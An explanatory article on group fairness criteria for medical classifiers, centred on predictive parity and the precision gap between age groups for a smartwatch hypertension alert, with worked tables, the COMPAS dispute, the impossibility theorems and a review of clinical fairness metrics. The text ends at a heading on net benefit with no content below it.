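# Predictive parity and other fairness criteria for medical classifiers: measuring and judging precision gaps between age groups

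## Precision, error rates and the fairness criteria built on them

A medical classifier is a program that uses data about a person, such as a scan, a blood result or a pulse signal from the wrist, to judge whether that person probably has a disease. Some classifiers now run on consumer devices. In 2025, US regulators cleared a smartwatch feature that alerts wearers to possible hypertension, or persistently high blood pressure. Predictive parity is one of several criteria for judging whether a classifier treats groups fairly. A classifier satisfies it if the same proportion of its alerts is correct in every group, such as the young and the old.

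Someone whose watch has just alerted them to possible hypertension will mostly want to know how likely they are to have it. The answer can depend on age. Hypertension is more common in older people, so an alert is more often correct for them than for younger people, even if the watch works equally well for both groups.

### The two-by-two table

Suppose 400 people try such a watch, 200 aged 60 or over and 200 under 40 (all numbers here are invented). Investigators then measure everyone's blood pressure with a method they treat as correct, called the reference standard. The results for each age group form a two-by-two table of alert against disease.

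| | Has hypertension | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, flagged | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Older, not flagged | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Younger, flagged | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Younger, not flagged | 8 | 162 | 170 |

Among the older wearers there are 60 true positives, 10 false positives, 40 false negatives (people with hypertension whom the watch missed) and 90 true negatives. The basic measures are all fractions calculated from such counts, and most confusion about them concerns the denominator.

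Prevalence, or the base rate, is the share of a group that has the disease. It is 50 per cent for the older wearers (100 out of 200) and 10 per cent for the younger ones (20 out of 200).

Sensitivity and specificity are calculated down the columns, separately for people with and without the disease. Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the watch flags, here 60 of 100 older wearers and 12 of 20 younger ones, or 60 per cent in each group. Machine-learning researchers call this recall, or the true positive rate. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the watch leaves unflagged, here 90 of 100 older wearers and 162 of 180 younger ones, or 90 per cent in each group. The remaining 10 per cent is the false positive rate.

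The predictive values are calculated along the rows, which group people by whether the watch flagged them. Positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of flagged people who have the disease. It is 60 of 70, or 86 per cent, for older wearers and 12 of 30, or 40 per cent, for younger wearers. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged people who are free of the disease. It is lower for older wearers, at 90 of 130, or 69 per cent, than for younger wearers, at 162 of 170, or 95 per cent.

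The watch flags the same share of wearers with hypertension in both age groups, and the same share of those without it, but 86 per cent of its alerts are correct in one group and 40 per cent in the other. This difference of 46 percentage points is the precision gap. Across both groups, 72 of the 100 flagged wearers have hypertension. A manufacturer that published only this pooled precision of 72 per cent would hide the gap and give a figure that matches neither group.

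### Scores, thresholds and calibration

Most classifiers first calculate a score, often a number between 0 and 1, and then flag anyone whose score exceeds a threshold that the makers have chosen. Lowering the threshold flags more people who have the disease, but also more people who don't. Sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values therefore depend on the threshold as well as the classifier, and two groups can have equal PPV at one threshold and unequal PPV at another.

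In *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026) collected 63 fairness metrics from 42 papers. They found that 33 of the metrics use a model's yes-or-no output, and they object that the threshold used to produce that output is often arbitrary.

When a score is meant to be a probability, evaluators can also check its calibration, which doesn't require a threshold. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) explains to clinicians that if a model predicts a 30 per cent risk, the event should happen about 30 per cent of the time.

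### Five criteria

Each fairness criterion discussed here requires one of these quantities to be the same in every group. In the formulas below, Y = 1 means that a person has the disease, Ŷ = 1 that the classifier flags them, and S is their score. The vertical bar means "among". *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) sets out the same five criteria for clinical risk models in nearly the same notation.

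Predictive parity takes the standpoint of the flagged patient. Now that I have had an alert, am I as likely to be ill as a flagged person of another age? The criterion requires equal PPV at the threshold in use:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, young) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, old)

*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) explains predictive parity as the requirement that a positive prediction mean the same thing regardless of group. The hypothetical watch fails this criterion badly, with a precision of 40 per cent in one age group and 86 per cent in the other.

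Equal opportunity starts from the sick patient, who may have had no alert at all. If I have hypertension, is the watch as likely to catch it as it would be at another age? Only sensitivity has to be equal, and the criterion places no demand on what happens to healthy people:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, young) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, old)

Equalized odds keeps that demand and brings in the healthy patient, whose question is whether the watch is more likely to alarm them for nothing because of their age. Sensitivity and specificity must both be equal:

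P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, young) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, old), for y = 0 and for y = 1

The invented watch satisfies equalized odds exactly, with 60 per cent sensitivity and 90 per cent specificity in each group, yet its precision differs by 46 points between groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved more generally that if prevalence differs between groups, an imperfect classifier with equal PPV must have unequal error rates.

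Statistical parity leaves the disease out of account. Anyone who straps on the watch can ask whether people of their age get alerts as often as everyone else:

P(Ŷ = 1 | young) = P(Ŷ = 1 | old)

Here the watch flags 15 per cent of the younger wearers and 35 per cent of the older ones. Garg, Villasenor and Foggo (2020) point out in *Fairness Metrics* that when base rates differ, statistical parity rules out even a perfect predictor. A watch that never erred would fail statistical parity because it would flag half of the older wearers and a tenth of the younger ones.

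Calibration within groups applies to the score, not the alert. It matters to a patient who sees that an app shows a 30 per cent risk and wants to know whether that figure is accurate for people their age.

P(Y = 1 | S = s, young) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, old) = s, for every score s

Garg and colleagues distinguish this from a weaker condition, which drops the final "= s". If everyone with a score of 0.3 had a 45 per cent chance of disease, whether young or old, the score would meet only the weaker condition. Relabelling the scores is enough to fix this.

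A score can be calibrated within each group and still fail predictive parity, as Chouldechova notes, because PPV averages over everyone above the threshold and the groups' risks may be distributed differently there. For example, the threshold might be 50 per cent, with every flagged person at a risk of either 60 or 90 per cent, correctly stated in both age groups. If 70 of 100 flagged older people are at 90 per cent and 30 are at 60, then 81 of the 100 have the disease. If only 20 of 100 flagged younger people are at 90 per cent and 80 are at 60, then 66 have it, which leaves a PPV gap of 15 points between the groups.

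Tang, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning*, suggest that ordinary training, with no fairness constraint, can produce predictive parity as a by-product. That claim is reasonable for scores but does not carry over to alerts, for the reason just given. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) presents conflicting statements on this question and reports that calibration does not necessarily produce equal predictive values when the groups have different risk distributions.

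### Where the dispute began

The argument over these criteria became public in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a criminal defendant will reoffend. The company Northpointe sells it, and some American courts use it. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of about 7,200 people in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the following two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 per cent of black defendants had a medium or high score, against 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, 28 per cent of black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants had a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black people. In its *Response to ProPublica*, Northpointe rejected that conclusion and appealed to predictive parity. Among defendants with higher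 scores, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants had reoffended, and the company considered these rates close enough to call the score fair.

Both sets of figures were right, and both appear in ProPublica's own tables. The reporters compared error rates among defendants who did not reoffend and those who did, the equivalents of healthy and sick patients. The company compared precision, the share of flagged defendants who went on to reoffend, which matters to a judge looking at a flagged defendant. ProPublica argued in its reply that things look very different from the perspective of defendants whom the score wrongly marks as future criminals. Chouldechova showed that because the base rates differed, at 51 per cent for black and 39 per cent for white defendants in the data, near-equal precision made some imbalance in the error rates unavoidable.

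*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in how the reporters assembled the data had inflated the two-year reoffending rate to 45.1 per cent. The corrected rate was 36.2 per cent. This kind of error distorts predictive values but barely changes error rates, so the predictive values of 63 and 59 per cent are probably both too high, while ProPublica's main figures, which are error rates, are largely unaffected. Likewise, a dataset with the wrong share of hypertensive patients distorts a classifier's precision more than its error rates.

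### The names are unreliable

Papers define "predictive parity" differently. Chouldechova, and Garg and colleagues, both use it to mean only equal PPV, which is the sense used above. Tang and colleagues also require equal NPV, as does a clinical study, *Machine learning for prediction of childhood mental health problems in social care*. *Fairmetrics* (2025), which describes a software package for evaluating fairness, avoids the ambiguity by listing "positive" and "negative" predictive parity separately.

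The choice of definition can change whether a classifier satisfies predictive parity. If engineers improved the invented watch so that it wrongly flagged only 2 of the healthy younger wearers instead of 18, precision for the young would rise to 12 of 14, the same six in seven as for older wearers. The watch would then satisfy predictive parity in the narrow sense. It would still fail the two-sided definition, because NPV would still be 96 per cent for the young and 69 per cent for the old.

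The table below lists the most common alternatives, taken mainly from Garg and colleagues, *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* and *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026).

| Criterion | Other names in the literature |
|---|---|
| Predictive parity (equal PPV) | PPV parity, positive predictive parity, false discovery rate parity |
| Equal PPV and equal NPV | overall predictive parity, predictive rate parity, conditional use accuracy equality, sufficiency; sometimes just "predictive parity" |
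| Equal opportunity (equal sensitivity) | equality of opportunity, true positive rate parity, false negative rate parity |
| Equal specificity alone | predictive equality, false positive rate parity |
| Equalized odds | error rate balance, conditional procedure accuracy equality, disparate mistreatment, separation |
| Statistical parity | demographic parity, group fairness, equal acceptance rates, independence |
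| Calibration within groups | well-calibration; for the weaker condition, test fairness or matching conditional frequencies |

The literature uses these terms less consistently than this. Tang and colleagues give "no disparate mistreatment" as a synonym for predictive parity, although other authors use that name for equalized odds. "Predictive equality" is easily confused with "predictive parity", but the first concerns healthy people and the second concerns people the classifier flags. Matos and colleagues at one point write "predictive parity" for a criterion about false positive rates that their own table correctly lists as predictive equality. There are also numerical errors. In a worked example about loans, Garg and colleagues swap the false positive rates of their two groups, which readers can confirm from the counts beside them. Chakradeo and colleagues advise readers to worry less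 about the terms and to work out which quantity the authors actually compared. This is good advice, and a two-by-two table for each group is usually enough to follow it.

*The Potential of AI in Nursing Care* (Nanevski, Jäger and colleagues, 2025) reports on models trained to predict which patients in two German hospitals would fall. It correctly defines predictive parity as equal PPV, but illustrates it with an example that is much closer to equal opportunity. In the example, two patients, aged 70 and 90, have the same high risk of falling. The model has identified the 90-year-old, and the paper says predictive parity requires it to identify the 70-year-old as well, so that this patient does not miss out on prevention. This is a requirement to find people who are at risk, whereas predictive parity concerns only the patients the model flags.

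At the larger hospital, Nanevski and colleagues report breaches of predictive parity for patients over 40. These breaches reflect false alarms, whereas the example suggests that the model was overlooking these patients. The share of flags that were wrong was about 1.45 times as high among patients aged 80 to 90 as among those aged 30 to 40, with a wide interval from 0.95 to 1.63. Among patients who fell, the model missed a smaller share of those aged 80 to 90 than of those aged 30 to 40.

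## Why precision and error rates cannot both be equal when disease rates differ by age

The invented watch had equal error rates in both age groups, so its 46-point precision gap came entirely from the difference in prevalence. Bayes' rule explains why. It converts the chance that an ill person gets an alert into the chance that a person with an alert is ill, and it also gives the size of the gap for the real watch.

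### From error rates to precision

Let p be the prevalence in a group. The watch flags a fraction of the ill equal to its sensitivity, so true positives make up p × sensitivity of the whole group. It also flags a fraction of the healthy equal to 1 − specificity, so false positives make up (1 − p) × (1 − specificity). Precision follows from these two shares:

PPV = p × sensitivity / [p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)]

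NPV follows in the same way from the people whom the watch leaves unflagged:

NPV = (1 − p) × specificity / [(1 − p) × specificity + p × (1 − sensitivity)]

The effect of prevalence is easier to see in odds, meaning a probability divided by its complement. A prevalence of 50 per cent is odds of 1, and a prevalence of 10 per cent is odds of one ninth. Dividing the true positives by the false positives gives

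PPV/(1 − PPV) = p/(1 − p) × sensitivity/(1 − specificity)

The last fraction is the positive likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely an alert is for an ill person than for a healthy one. For the invented watch it is 0.6/0.1, or 6, at every age. An alert therefore raises the odds of illness from 1 to 6 for older wearers, a precision of 86 per cent, and from 1/9 to 2/3 for younger wearers, a precision of 40 per cent. If two groups have the same error rates, an alert multiplies their prevalence odds by the same ratio, so odds that differ before the alert also differ after it.

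### The hypertension alert by age

The alert cleared in 2025 is Apple's Hypertension Notification Feature. Apple (2025) tested it against home blood-pressure readings, counting an average of 130/80 or above as hypertension. The watch flagged 241 of 585 participants with hypertension and 99 of 1,278 without it, so its sensitivity was 41.2 per cent and its specificity 92.3 per cent. Of the 340 participants flagged, 241 had hypertension, a precision of 70.9 per cent, as reported in the clearance summary from the US device regulator, the FDA (2025).

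That precision comes from a sample in which 31.4 per cent of people had hypertension. In a research letter in JAMA in February 2026, Jordana Cohen and colleagues asked what it would be among the Americans who might use the feature. According to HCPLive's *Apple Watch Hypertension Notifications May Give False Reassurance*, they used data from 3,983 participants in a national health survey, representing 127 million adults. All were at least 22, not pregnant, unaware of having hypertension and not on medication for it. The relevant prevalence is therefore that of undiagnosed hypertension. University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability* gives this as 14 per cent for people under 30 and 45 per cent for people of 60 or over.

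The rest is multiplication. For 10,000 people in each age group:

| | Under 30 | 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Have hypertension | 1,400 | 4,500 |
| True positives (41.2% of those) | 577 | 1,854 |
| False negatives | 823 | 2,646 |
| Do not have hypertension | 8,600 | 5,500 |
| False positives (7.7% of those) | 662 | 424 |
| True negatives | 7,938 | 5,076 |
| PPV | 577/1,239 = 47% | 1,854/2,278 = 81% |
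| NPV | 7,938/8,761 = 91% | 5,076/7,722 = 66% |

These figures match the published results. *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension* (Lin, 2026) reports that the probability of hypertension after an alert is 47 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 39 to 56) for the younger group and 81 per cent (76 to 86) for the older, a precision gap of 34 points. The published NPV for the younger group is 90 per cent rather than 91, presumably because the researchers used an unrounded prevalence slightly above 14 per cent.

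NPV, by contrast, is lower for older wearers. A 25-year-old who gets an alert has slightly less than an even chance of having hypertension, while a 65-year-old who gets no alert still has about a one-in-three chance. Cohen told MedTech Dive that wearers who get no alert should not be very reassured, especially if they are older or at higher risk, and that they still need regular cuff measurements.

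The same article says the feature's performance varied by age, race and ethnicity. This is misleading because the researchers applied the same sensitivity and specificity to everyone, so the analysis could not have found that the watch works better in one group than in another. The whole 34-point gap comes from differences in prevalence. Using fixed rates is also a simplification. The FDA summary reports higher sensitivity and lower specificity at 60 and over, so the gap among real wearers may be somewhat different.

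### Chouldechova's equation

Chouldechova rearranged the same relation so that the false positive rate (FPR, or 1 − specificity) stands alone. Writing FNR for the false negative rate, or 1 − sensitivity, and solving the odds formula for FPR gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This is an identity, so it holds for any classifier that correctly flags at least one patient, regardless of how it was built or which threshold it uses.

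If two groups have equal precision and equal false negative rates, the second and third factors are the same in both, so the ratio of their false positive rates must equal the ratio of their prevalence odds. Those odds are 0.163 for the younger group and 0.818 for the older, so healthy older people must get false alarms at five times the rate of healthy younger people. If precision and the false positive rate are equal instead, sensitivity must be five times as high in the younger group. Since sensitivity can't exceed 100 per cent, the watch could find at most a fifth of the older cases. If both error rates are equal, the odds of being ill after an alert are five times as high in the older group, as they are for the real watch under Cohen's assumptions.

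Moving the threshold doesn't help. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) plots error rates and precision across all thresholds for a calibrated score, using groups with prevalences of 50 and 30 per cent, and finds that no threshold closes the gap.

The equation also shows what it would take to bring the younger group up to 81 per cent precision. With sensitivity unchanged at 41.2 per cent,

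FPR = 0.14/0.86 × 0.19/0.81 × 0.412 = 0.016

so specificity would have to rise from 92.3 to about 98.4 per cent. In the table, false positives among the young would fall from 662 to 135. Better sensitivity could not do the job alone. If the watch caught every one of the 1,400 younger people with hypertension and still raised 662 false alarms, its precision would be only 68 per cent.

The watch would also satisfy predictive parity if its specificity for older wearers were lowered until it flagged 38 per cent of the healthy ones. This would reduce precision for older wearers to 47 per cent without making anyone better off.

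### The theorem about scores

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a related result for risk scores, with medical testing as one of their examples. They set three conditions. The score must be calibrated within each group. People who have the disease must have the same average score in both groups (balance for the positive class). People who don't have it must also have the same average score in both groups (balance for the negative class). A score can meet all three conditions only if prevalence is equal in the two groups or the data allow perfect prediction.

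The proof is short. Let x be the average score of healthy people and y that of ill people. If the score is calibrated, the average over a whole group equals the group's prevalence, so

(1 − p) × x + p × y = p

which rearranges to x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y). Balance requires the same x and y in both groups. For the two age groups this means that x is both 0.163 × (1 − y) and 0.818 × (1 − y), and the only way to satisfy both is y = 1 and x = 0. Every ill person then has a score of 1 and every healthy person a score of 0.

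An app that displayed each wearer's risk would have this problem. Suppose it showed younger wearers a risk of 47 per cent after an alert and 9 per cent without one, and older wearers 81 and 34 per cent. Those figures are correct for each group, so the display is calibrated. But among wearers with hypertension, the average risk shown would be 25 per cent for the younger group and 54 per cent for the older group. Among wearers without it, the averages would be 12 and 38 per cent. Older wearers without hypertension would therefore see a higher risk, on average, than younger wearers who have it.

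Chouldechova's theorem concerns a yes-or-no alert at one threshold and requires only predictive parity, whereas the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues needs no threshold and requires calibration, which covers everyone, including people with low scores. When Kleinberg and colleagues apply their theorem to a yes-or-no classifier, they treat the share of ill people among those given each output as that output's score. Calibration then means equal PPV and equal NPV, a stronger condition than predictive parity. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) derives both results from the fact used in the proof above, that a group's average is the prevalence-weighted mean of the averages for its ill and healthy members.

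### Ways out

Equal prevalence removes the conflict, but hypertension is not equally common among 25-year-olds and 65-year-olds. Even when prevalence is equal, precision and error rates can both match across groups but need not. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that giving everyone a score equal to the shared prevalence would then meet all their conditions, but such a score is useless. Smola and Smola's main theorem is that whenever two groups' data differ, a classifier can pass every test on a finite list of fairness criteria and still fail another, even if prevalence is equal.

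Perfect prediction is the other exception in both theorems as usually stated. For predictive parity, the exception also covers some imperfect classifiers that never raise a false alarm. A watch with no false alarms would have 100 per cent precision at every age. If it missed 59 per cent of cases in both groups, it would still satisfy both predictive parity and equalized odds. It would not satisfy Kleinberg's calibration condition, because its NPV would be 91 per cent for the young and 68 per cent for the old. *Beyond Impossibility* (2022) adds a classifier that is wrong about everybody, which also treats all groups identically. No detector for hypertension is close to any of these cases.

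A more practical course is to drop one of the three equalities. Equal opportunity and predictive parity can hold together if specificity is allowed to differ, as in the watch with 98.4 per cent specificity for the young. Healthy older wearers would then get more false alarms than healthy younger ones, at 7.7 per cent against 1.6 per cent. Such a watch would also be hard to build, because an alert would have to be 26 times as likely in a young person with hypertension as in one without, and the present likelihood ratio is 5.35. Raising the threshold for the young would reduce false alarms but also lose true positives, so the makers would need a detector that separates ill from healthy much better in that group.

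Garg and colleagues show that statistical parity can also coexist with predictive parity if each group's sensitivity is inversely proportional to its prevalence. They warn that this ruins the classifier when prevalences differ widely. For the two age groups, sensitivity would have to be 3.2 times as high among younger people as among older people. Even if the watch detected every younger person with hypertension, it could detect no more than 31 per cent of older people with the condition.

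### Settling for approximately equal

The theorems rule out exact equality, which few evaluators would require. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version of their theorem. If a score nearly satisfies the three conditions, then prevalence must be nearly equal or prediction nearly perfect, and both approximations tighten as the violations shrink to zero. But they don't specify the function that defines "nearly", so an evaluator with a tolerance of 5 points can't use the theorem to calculate how close to equal prevalence, or how close to perfect prediction, must be.

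In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) let PPV and both error rates differ between groups by up to a fixed margin. They varied each quantity in steps of one percentage point and used a program to count the combinations that satisfy Chouldechova's equation. With no margin, there are 3,640 solutions, all with equal prevalence in the two groups. With a margin of 10 points, there are 199,314. With a margin of 5 points, they found many solutions as long as prevalence differed by less than 20 points, and the most when both prevalences were near 50 per cent.

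The rate of undiagnosed hypertension differs by 31 points between the two age groups, and in the younger group it is far from 50 per cent. If the watch's figures for older wearers stay fixed and the younger group gets the full 5 points of leeway on precision and sensitivity, its precision can be 76 per cent and its sensitivity 46 per cent. The equation then requires a false positive rate of at most 2.3 per cent for the younger group, 5.4 points below the older group's 7.7 per cent. That gap slightly exceeds the 5-point leeway, so even this generous version of parity is impossible unless the makers also change how the watch performs for older people.

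A margin in percentage points is lenient when rates are low. False positive rates of 2.7 and 7.7 per cent would count as equal under a 5-point margin, although healthy people in one group would get nearly three times as many false alarms. Similarly, a small difference in prevalence in percentage points can be a large difference in odds, which are what the equation uses. In Bell and colleagues' experiment with results from a Ukrainian-language exam, 4.3 per cent of female and 10.7 per cent of male students were positive cases. The difference was only 6.4 points, but no selection of any size met the constraints. In their employment data, where the rates were 44.3 and 48.7 per cent, the constraints could be met at every selection size.

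Those experiments used five datasets and 16 prediction tasks. For each task, the researchers fixed how many people a classifier could flag, capped its precision, and searched for a set of people to flag that would satisfy the fairness constraints without reducing precision. One dataset was medical, a questionnaire on diabetes symptoms from 520 patients in Bangladesh. Prevalence there was 90 per cent among women and 45 per cent among men, and a suitable set existed only if the classifier flagged between 5 and 10 per cent of patients.

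Because the search used the true outcomes, Bell and colleagues show that a suitable set of patients exists, but not that a model could find it from a pulse signal or a questionnaire. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites their work as evidence that impossibility results often overstate practical trade-offs (and gives the number of datasets as 18). That seems fair for groups with similar prevalence, but it's a poor guide to age groups, because the prevalence of many diseases differs more by age than by sex.

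### What the theorems leave open

Neither theorem gives the size of the precision gap, which depends on how good the classifier is. With prevalences of 14 and 45 per cent and the same error rates in both age groups, an alert issued at random has a likelihood ratio of 1 and a precision gap of 31 points, equal to the difference in prevalence. As the classifier improves, the gap first widens to 38 points at a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, then narrows to 18 points at a ratio of 20 and 5 points at about 91. The Apple Watch has a ratio of 5.35, a little past the peak, so a modest improvement that applied equally to all ages would shrink its gap only slightly.

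For some other pairs of criteria, the combined gap has an explicit minimum. Smola and Smola prove that the gap in alert rates plus the larger of the two gaps in error rates is at least the difference in prevalence multiplied by the classifier's signal, meaning its sensitivity minus its false positive rate. For the watch, that minimum is 0.31 × 0.335, or 10.4 points. With error rates equal, the entire gap is in the alert rates, which are 12.4 per cent for the young and 22.8 per cent for the old. A larger difference in prevalence or a stronger signal would raise the minimum.

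The mathematics also doesn't determine which criterion to give up, and Kleinberg and colleagues explicitly make no recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that equal false negative rates may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and calibration for a score that a physician reads against a single threshold. The watch's alert is closer to a screening test. As Lin describes it, the alert encourages the wearer to measure their blood pressure at home for seven days and then see a doctor. On that view, equal sensitivity takes priority and a precision gap is acceptable, but only if a week of measurements and worry is a small burden for the 53 per cent of flagged young people who do not have hypertension.

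## Choosing which criterion to hold a detector to

How much a needless week of home readings matters is a value judgement, and every fairness criterion rests on a similar judgement about whose errors matter most. Van de Sande, van Bommel and colleagues (2022) conclude in *Algorithmic fairness audits in intensive care medicine* that the right metric depends mainly on the clinical problem. The arguments for and against each criterion help to show which problems it suits.

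### The case for equal precision

When a patient has had an alert, their doctor wants to know how likely they are to have hypertension. Precision, unlike error rates, measures this directly. Matos and colleagues make this point in the preprint of their review, *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI* (2025), noting that predictive values can be more practical than error rates. Northpointe relied on a similar argument to defend COMPAS.

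Equal precision would also let a clinic follow one protocol for every alert. Currently, a doctor who has learned from older patients that four in five alerts are correct will overestimate the danger for a 25-year-old, whose alerts are correct about half the time.

However, the doctor and the wearer know the wearer's age. If the manufacturer publishes precision by age, or includes it in the alert, the doctor and wearer can allow for the gap in precision without any change to the watch. Predictive parity matters more when whoever acts on a flag can't see the patient's group or won't take it into account, as when a hospital system automatically books every flagged patient for the same invasive test.

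Predictive parity also doesn't account for the people the detector misses. A watch that correctly flagged one older and one younger wearer but missed every other case would be almost useless, despite having 100 per cent precision in both groups.

### Equal chances of being found

Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equal opportunity and equalized odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), with credit scores as their main example. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one, whatever group they belong to. In medicine, it requires that people who are ill have the same chance of being detected. A 25-year-old with hypertension gains little from knowing that alerts are as reliable at her age as at her grandmother's if her watch is more likely to miss hypertension in younger people.

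Hardt and his co-authors also argue that requiring equal error rates gives a classifier's owner an incentive to improve it. If the classifier works badly for one group, the requirement shifts the burden from that group to the owner, who can respond by making the classifier more accurate.

Markus (2025), who compared clinical prediction models for women and men, considers equalized odds more appropriate when outcome rates differ between groups. Such a difference is a good reason to prefer equalized odds to statistical parity, which even a perfect detector would fail, but not to predictive parity, which a perfect detector would satisfy along with equalized odds.

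Corbett-Davies, Goel and colleagues set out the main objection in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2023). Error rates depend on how risk is distributed within a group as well as on how the classifier treats people. Suppose everyone's risk is either 10 or 80 per cent, and a detector estimates each person's risk correctly and flags those at 80 per cent. If 500 of 1,000 older people and 100 of 1,000 younger people are at 80 per cent, the detector finds 400 of the 450 older people who are ill, a sensitivity of 89 per cent, but only 80 of the 170 younger people who are ill, or 47 per cent. Its precision is 80 per cent in both groups.

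To raise sensitivity for the young to 89 per cent, the detector would have to flag about 710 more young people, all at 10 per cent risk, of whom about 640 would be healthy. It would still leave older people at the same risk unflagged. The alternative is to stop flagging some older people at 80 per cent risk. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, warn that strict equality often works in this second way, known as levelling down, which worsens performance in the group that the model served well without improving it in the other.

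Defenders of equal opportunity can reply that the 10 per cent figure is partly a product of the detector. It means that a tenth of the people with a certain reading are ill, and a better sensor might pick them out. This is a good reply if a better sensor is feasible. Otherwise, flagging younger people at 10 per cent risk is justified only if the burden of follow-up is small enough to make it worthwhile at that risk, in which case it is probably worthwhile for older people at 10 per cent too.

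### One risk, one treatment

Corbett-Davies and Goel prefer to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone, at least where the harms and benefits of acting are the same. Patients with equal risk then get equal treatment. This requires the score to be calibrated within each group.

Brian Hedden gives a philosophical argument for calibration in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). He imagines people who each hold a coin labelled with its exact chance of landing heads. A program reads the label and predicts heads whenever the chance is above one half. It uses all the available information and treats everyone alike, so it is hard to see how it could be unfair. He then divides the people between two rooms. If the coins predicted to land heads each have a 75 per cent chance of doing so in one room and a 60 per cent chance in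 the other, the program's precision differs between the rooms, and its error rates can differ too. Hedden concludes that a perfectly fair predictor can violate every criterion he considers except calibration within groups, so fairness can't require the others.

If Hedden is right, a precision gap is not in itself unfair. It can still be a useful warning, because real detectors aren't given each person's true chance of having the condition. A watch has to estimate that chance from an imperfect pulse signal, which may be less informative at some ages than at others, and unequal precision or sensitivity may be the first evidence of that difference.

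In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) reach a similar position with a different argument. They study the best possible predictor, which knows each patient's group and makes full use of the data. It is calibrated in every group, but its error rates generally differ between groups if prevalence does. They therefore call equal performance an unreliable measure of fairness when the data accurately reflect differences between groups.

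Calibration alone is too weak a requirement. An app could ignore the pulse signal and show a 14 per cent risk to everyone under 30 and a 45 per cent risk to everyone aged 60 or over. It would be calibrated within both groups, but if it flagged everyone above 20 per cent, it would alert every older wearer and no younger one. An evaluator therefore also has to check discrimination in the statistical sense, meaning how well the score separates ill people from healthy people within each group.

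Two patients with the same risk may also benefit differently from treatment. Pfohl and colleagues say that accurate prediction serves every group if the benefit of treatment rises with risk and there is enough treatment for everyone who should get it. Neither condition always holds, and the first is doubtful when patients differ widely in age.

Few researchers check calibration by group. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024), a review of fairness studies in medicine, counted 184 uses of performance-based metrics, such as accuracy and error rates, but found calibration in only nine assessments.

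### What the 2026 review recommends

Matos and colleagues searched literature published between 2014 and 2024 for metrics and graded the 63 they found for clinical use as recommended under stated conditions, to be used with caution, or inadvisable. Only 19 were designed for health care, and only one measures clinical utility, meaning whether decisions based on the model leave patients better off.

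The table gives the review's verdicts on the metrics most relevant to a precision gap. It is based on the review's table of guidance, which does not contain the main text's error about "predictive parity". AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen ill person has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. The area under the precision–recall curve summarises precision across all levels of sensitivity.

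| Metric compared across groups | Verdict | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| PPV (predictive parity) and NPV | Use with caution | Report both, and only if predictive values matter for the decision |
| Sensitivity (equal opportunity) and false positive rate | Use with caution | Report both, and only if error rates matter for the decision |
| Equalized odds as a single measure | Inadvisable | Unclear how to combine the two error rates |
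| Calibration measures | Use with caution | Add a calibration plot for each group and a measure of discrimination |
| AUROC | Recommended | Only alongside a comparison of calibration |
| Area under the precision–recall curve | Inadvisable | Favours groups with higher prevalence |
| Share flagged (statistical parity) | Use with caution | Only if the groups don't differ in risk |
| Subgroup net benefit | Recommended | Needs a clear clinical rationale |

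In their verdict on equalized odds, Matos and colleagues object to merging the gaps in sensitivity and specificity into one number, because that hides whether the problem is missed cases or false alarms. They accept, with caution, reporting the two gaps separately, which gives readers everything they need to judge equalized odds. Their objection is about how to report errors and doesn't settle whether fairness requires equal error rates.

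Precision falls as prevalence falls, so a detector that separates ill from healthy people equally well at every age will still have a smaller area under the precision–recall curve for younger people, who are ill less often. An evaluator who compared the areas across age groups could mistake this difference in prevalence for a fault in the detector.

Matos and colleagues say evaluators should decide whether they trust the labels (the record of who is really ill) before choosing any of these metrics, because all measures of precision and error depend on the labels. Their example is a model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied in 2019, which used health-care costs as a stand-in for health needs. Black patients in the United States had lower costs because they had less access to care, so the model underestimated how ill they were. Comparing the share of each group that the model flagged, which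 doesn't require labels, might have exposed the problem earlier. Apple's study is less vulnerable to this problem because its labels came from participants' home readings, which don't depend on an earlier diagnosis by a doctor.

The grades are qualitative judgements, and the review did not test how the metrics behave on patient data. Its most useful finding may be that little of the literature measures whether patients benefit.

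### Net benefit and the hypertension alert

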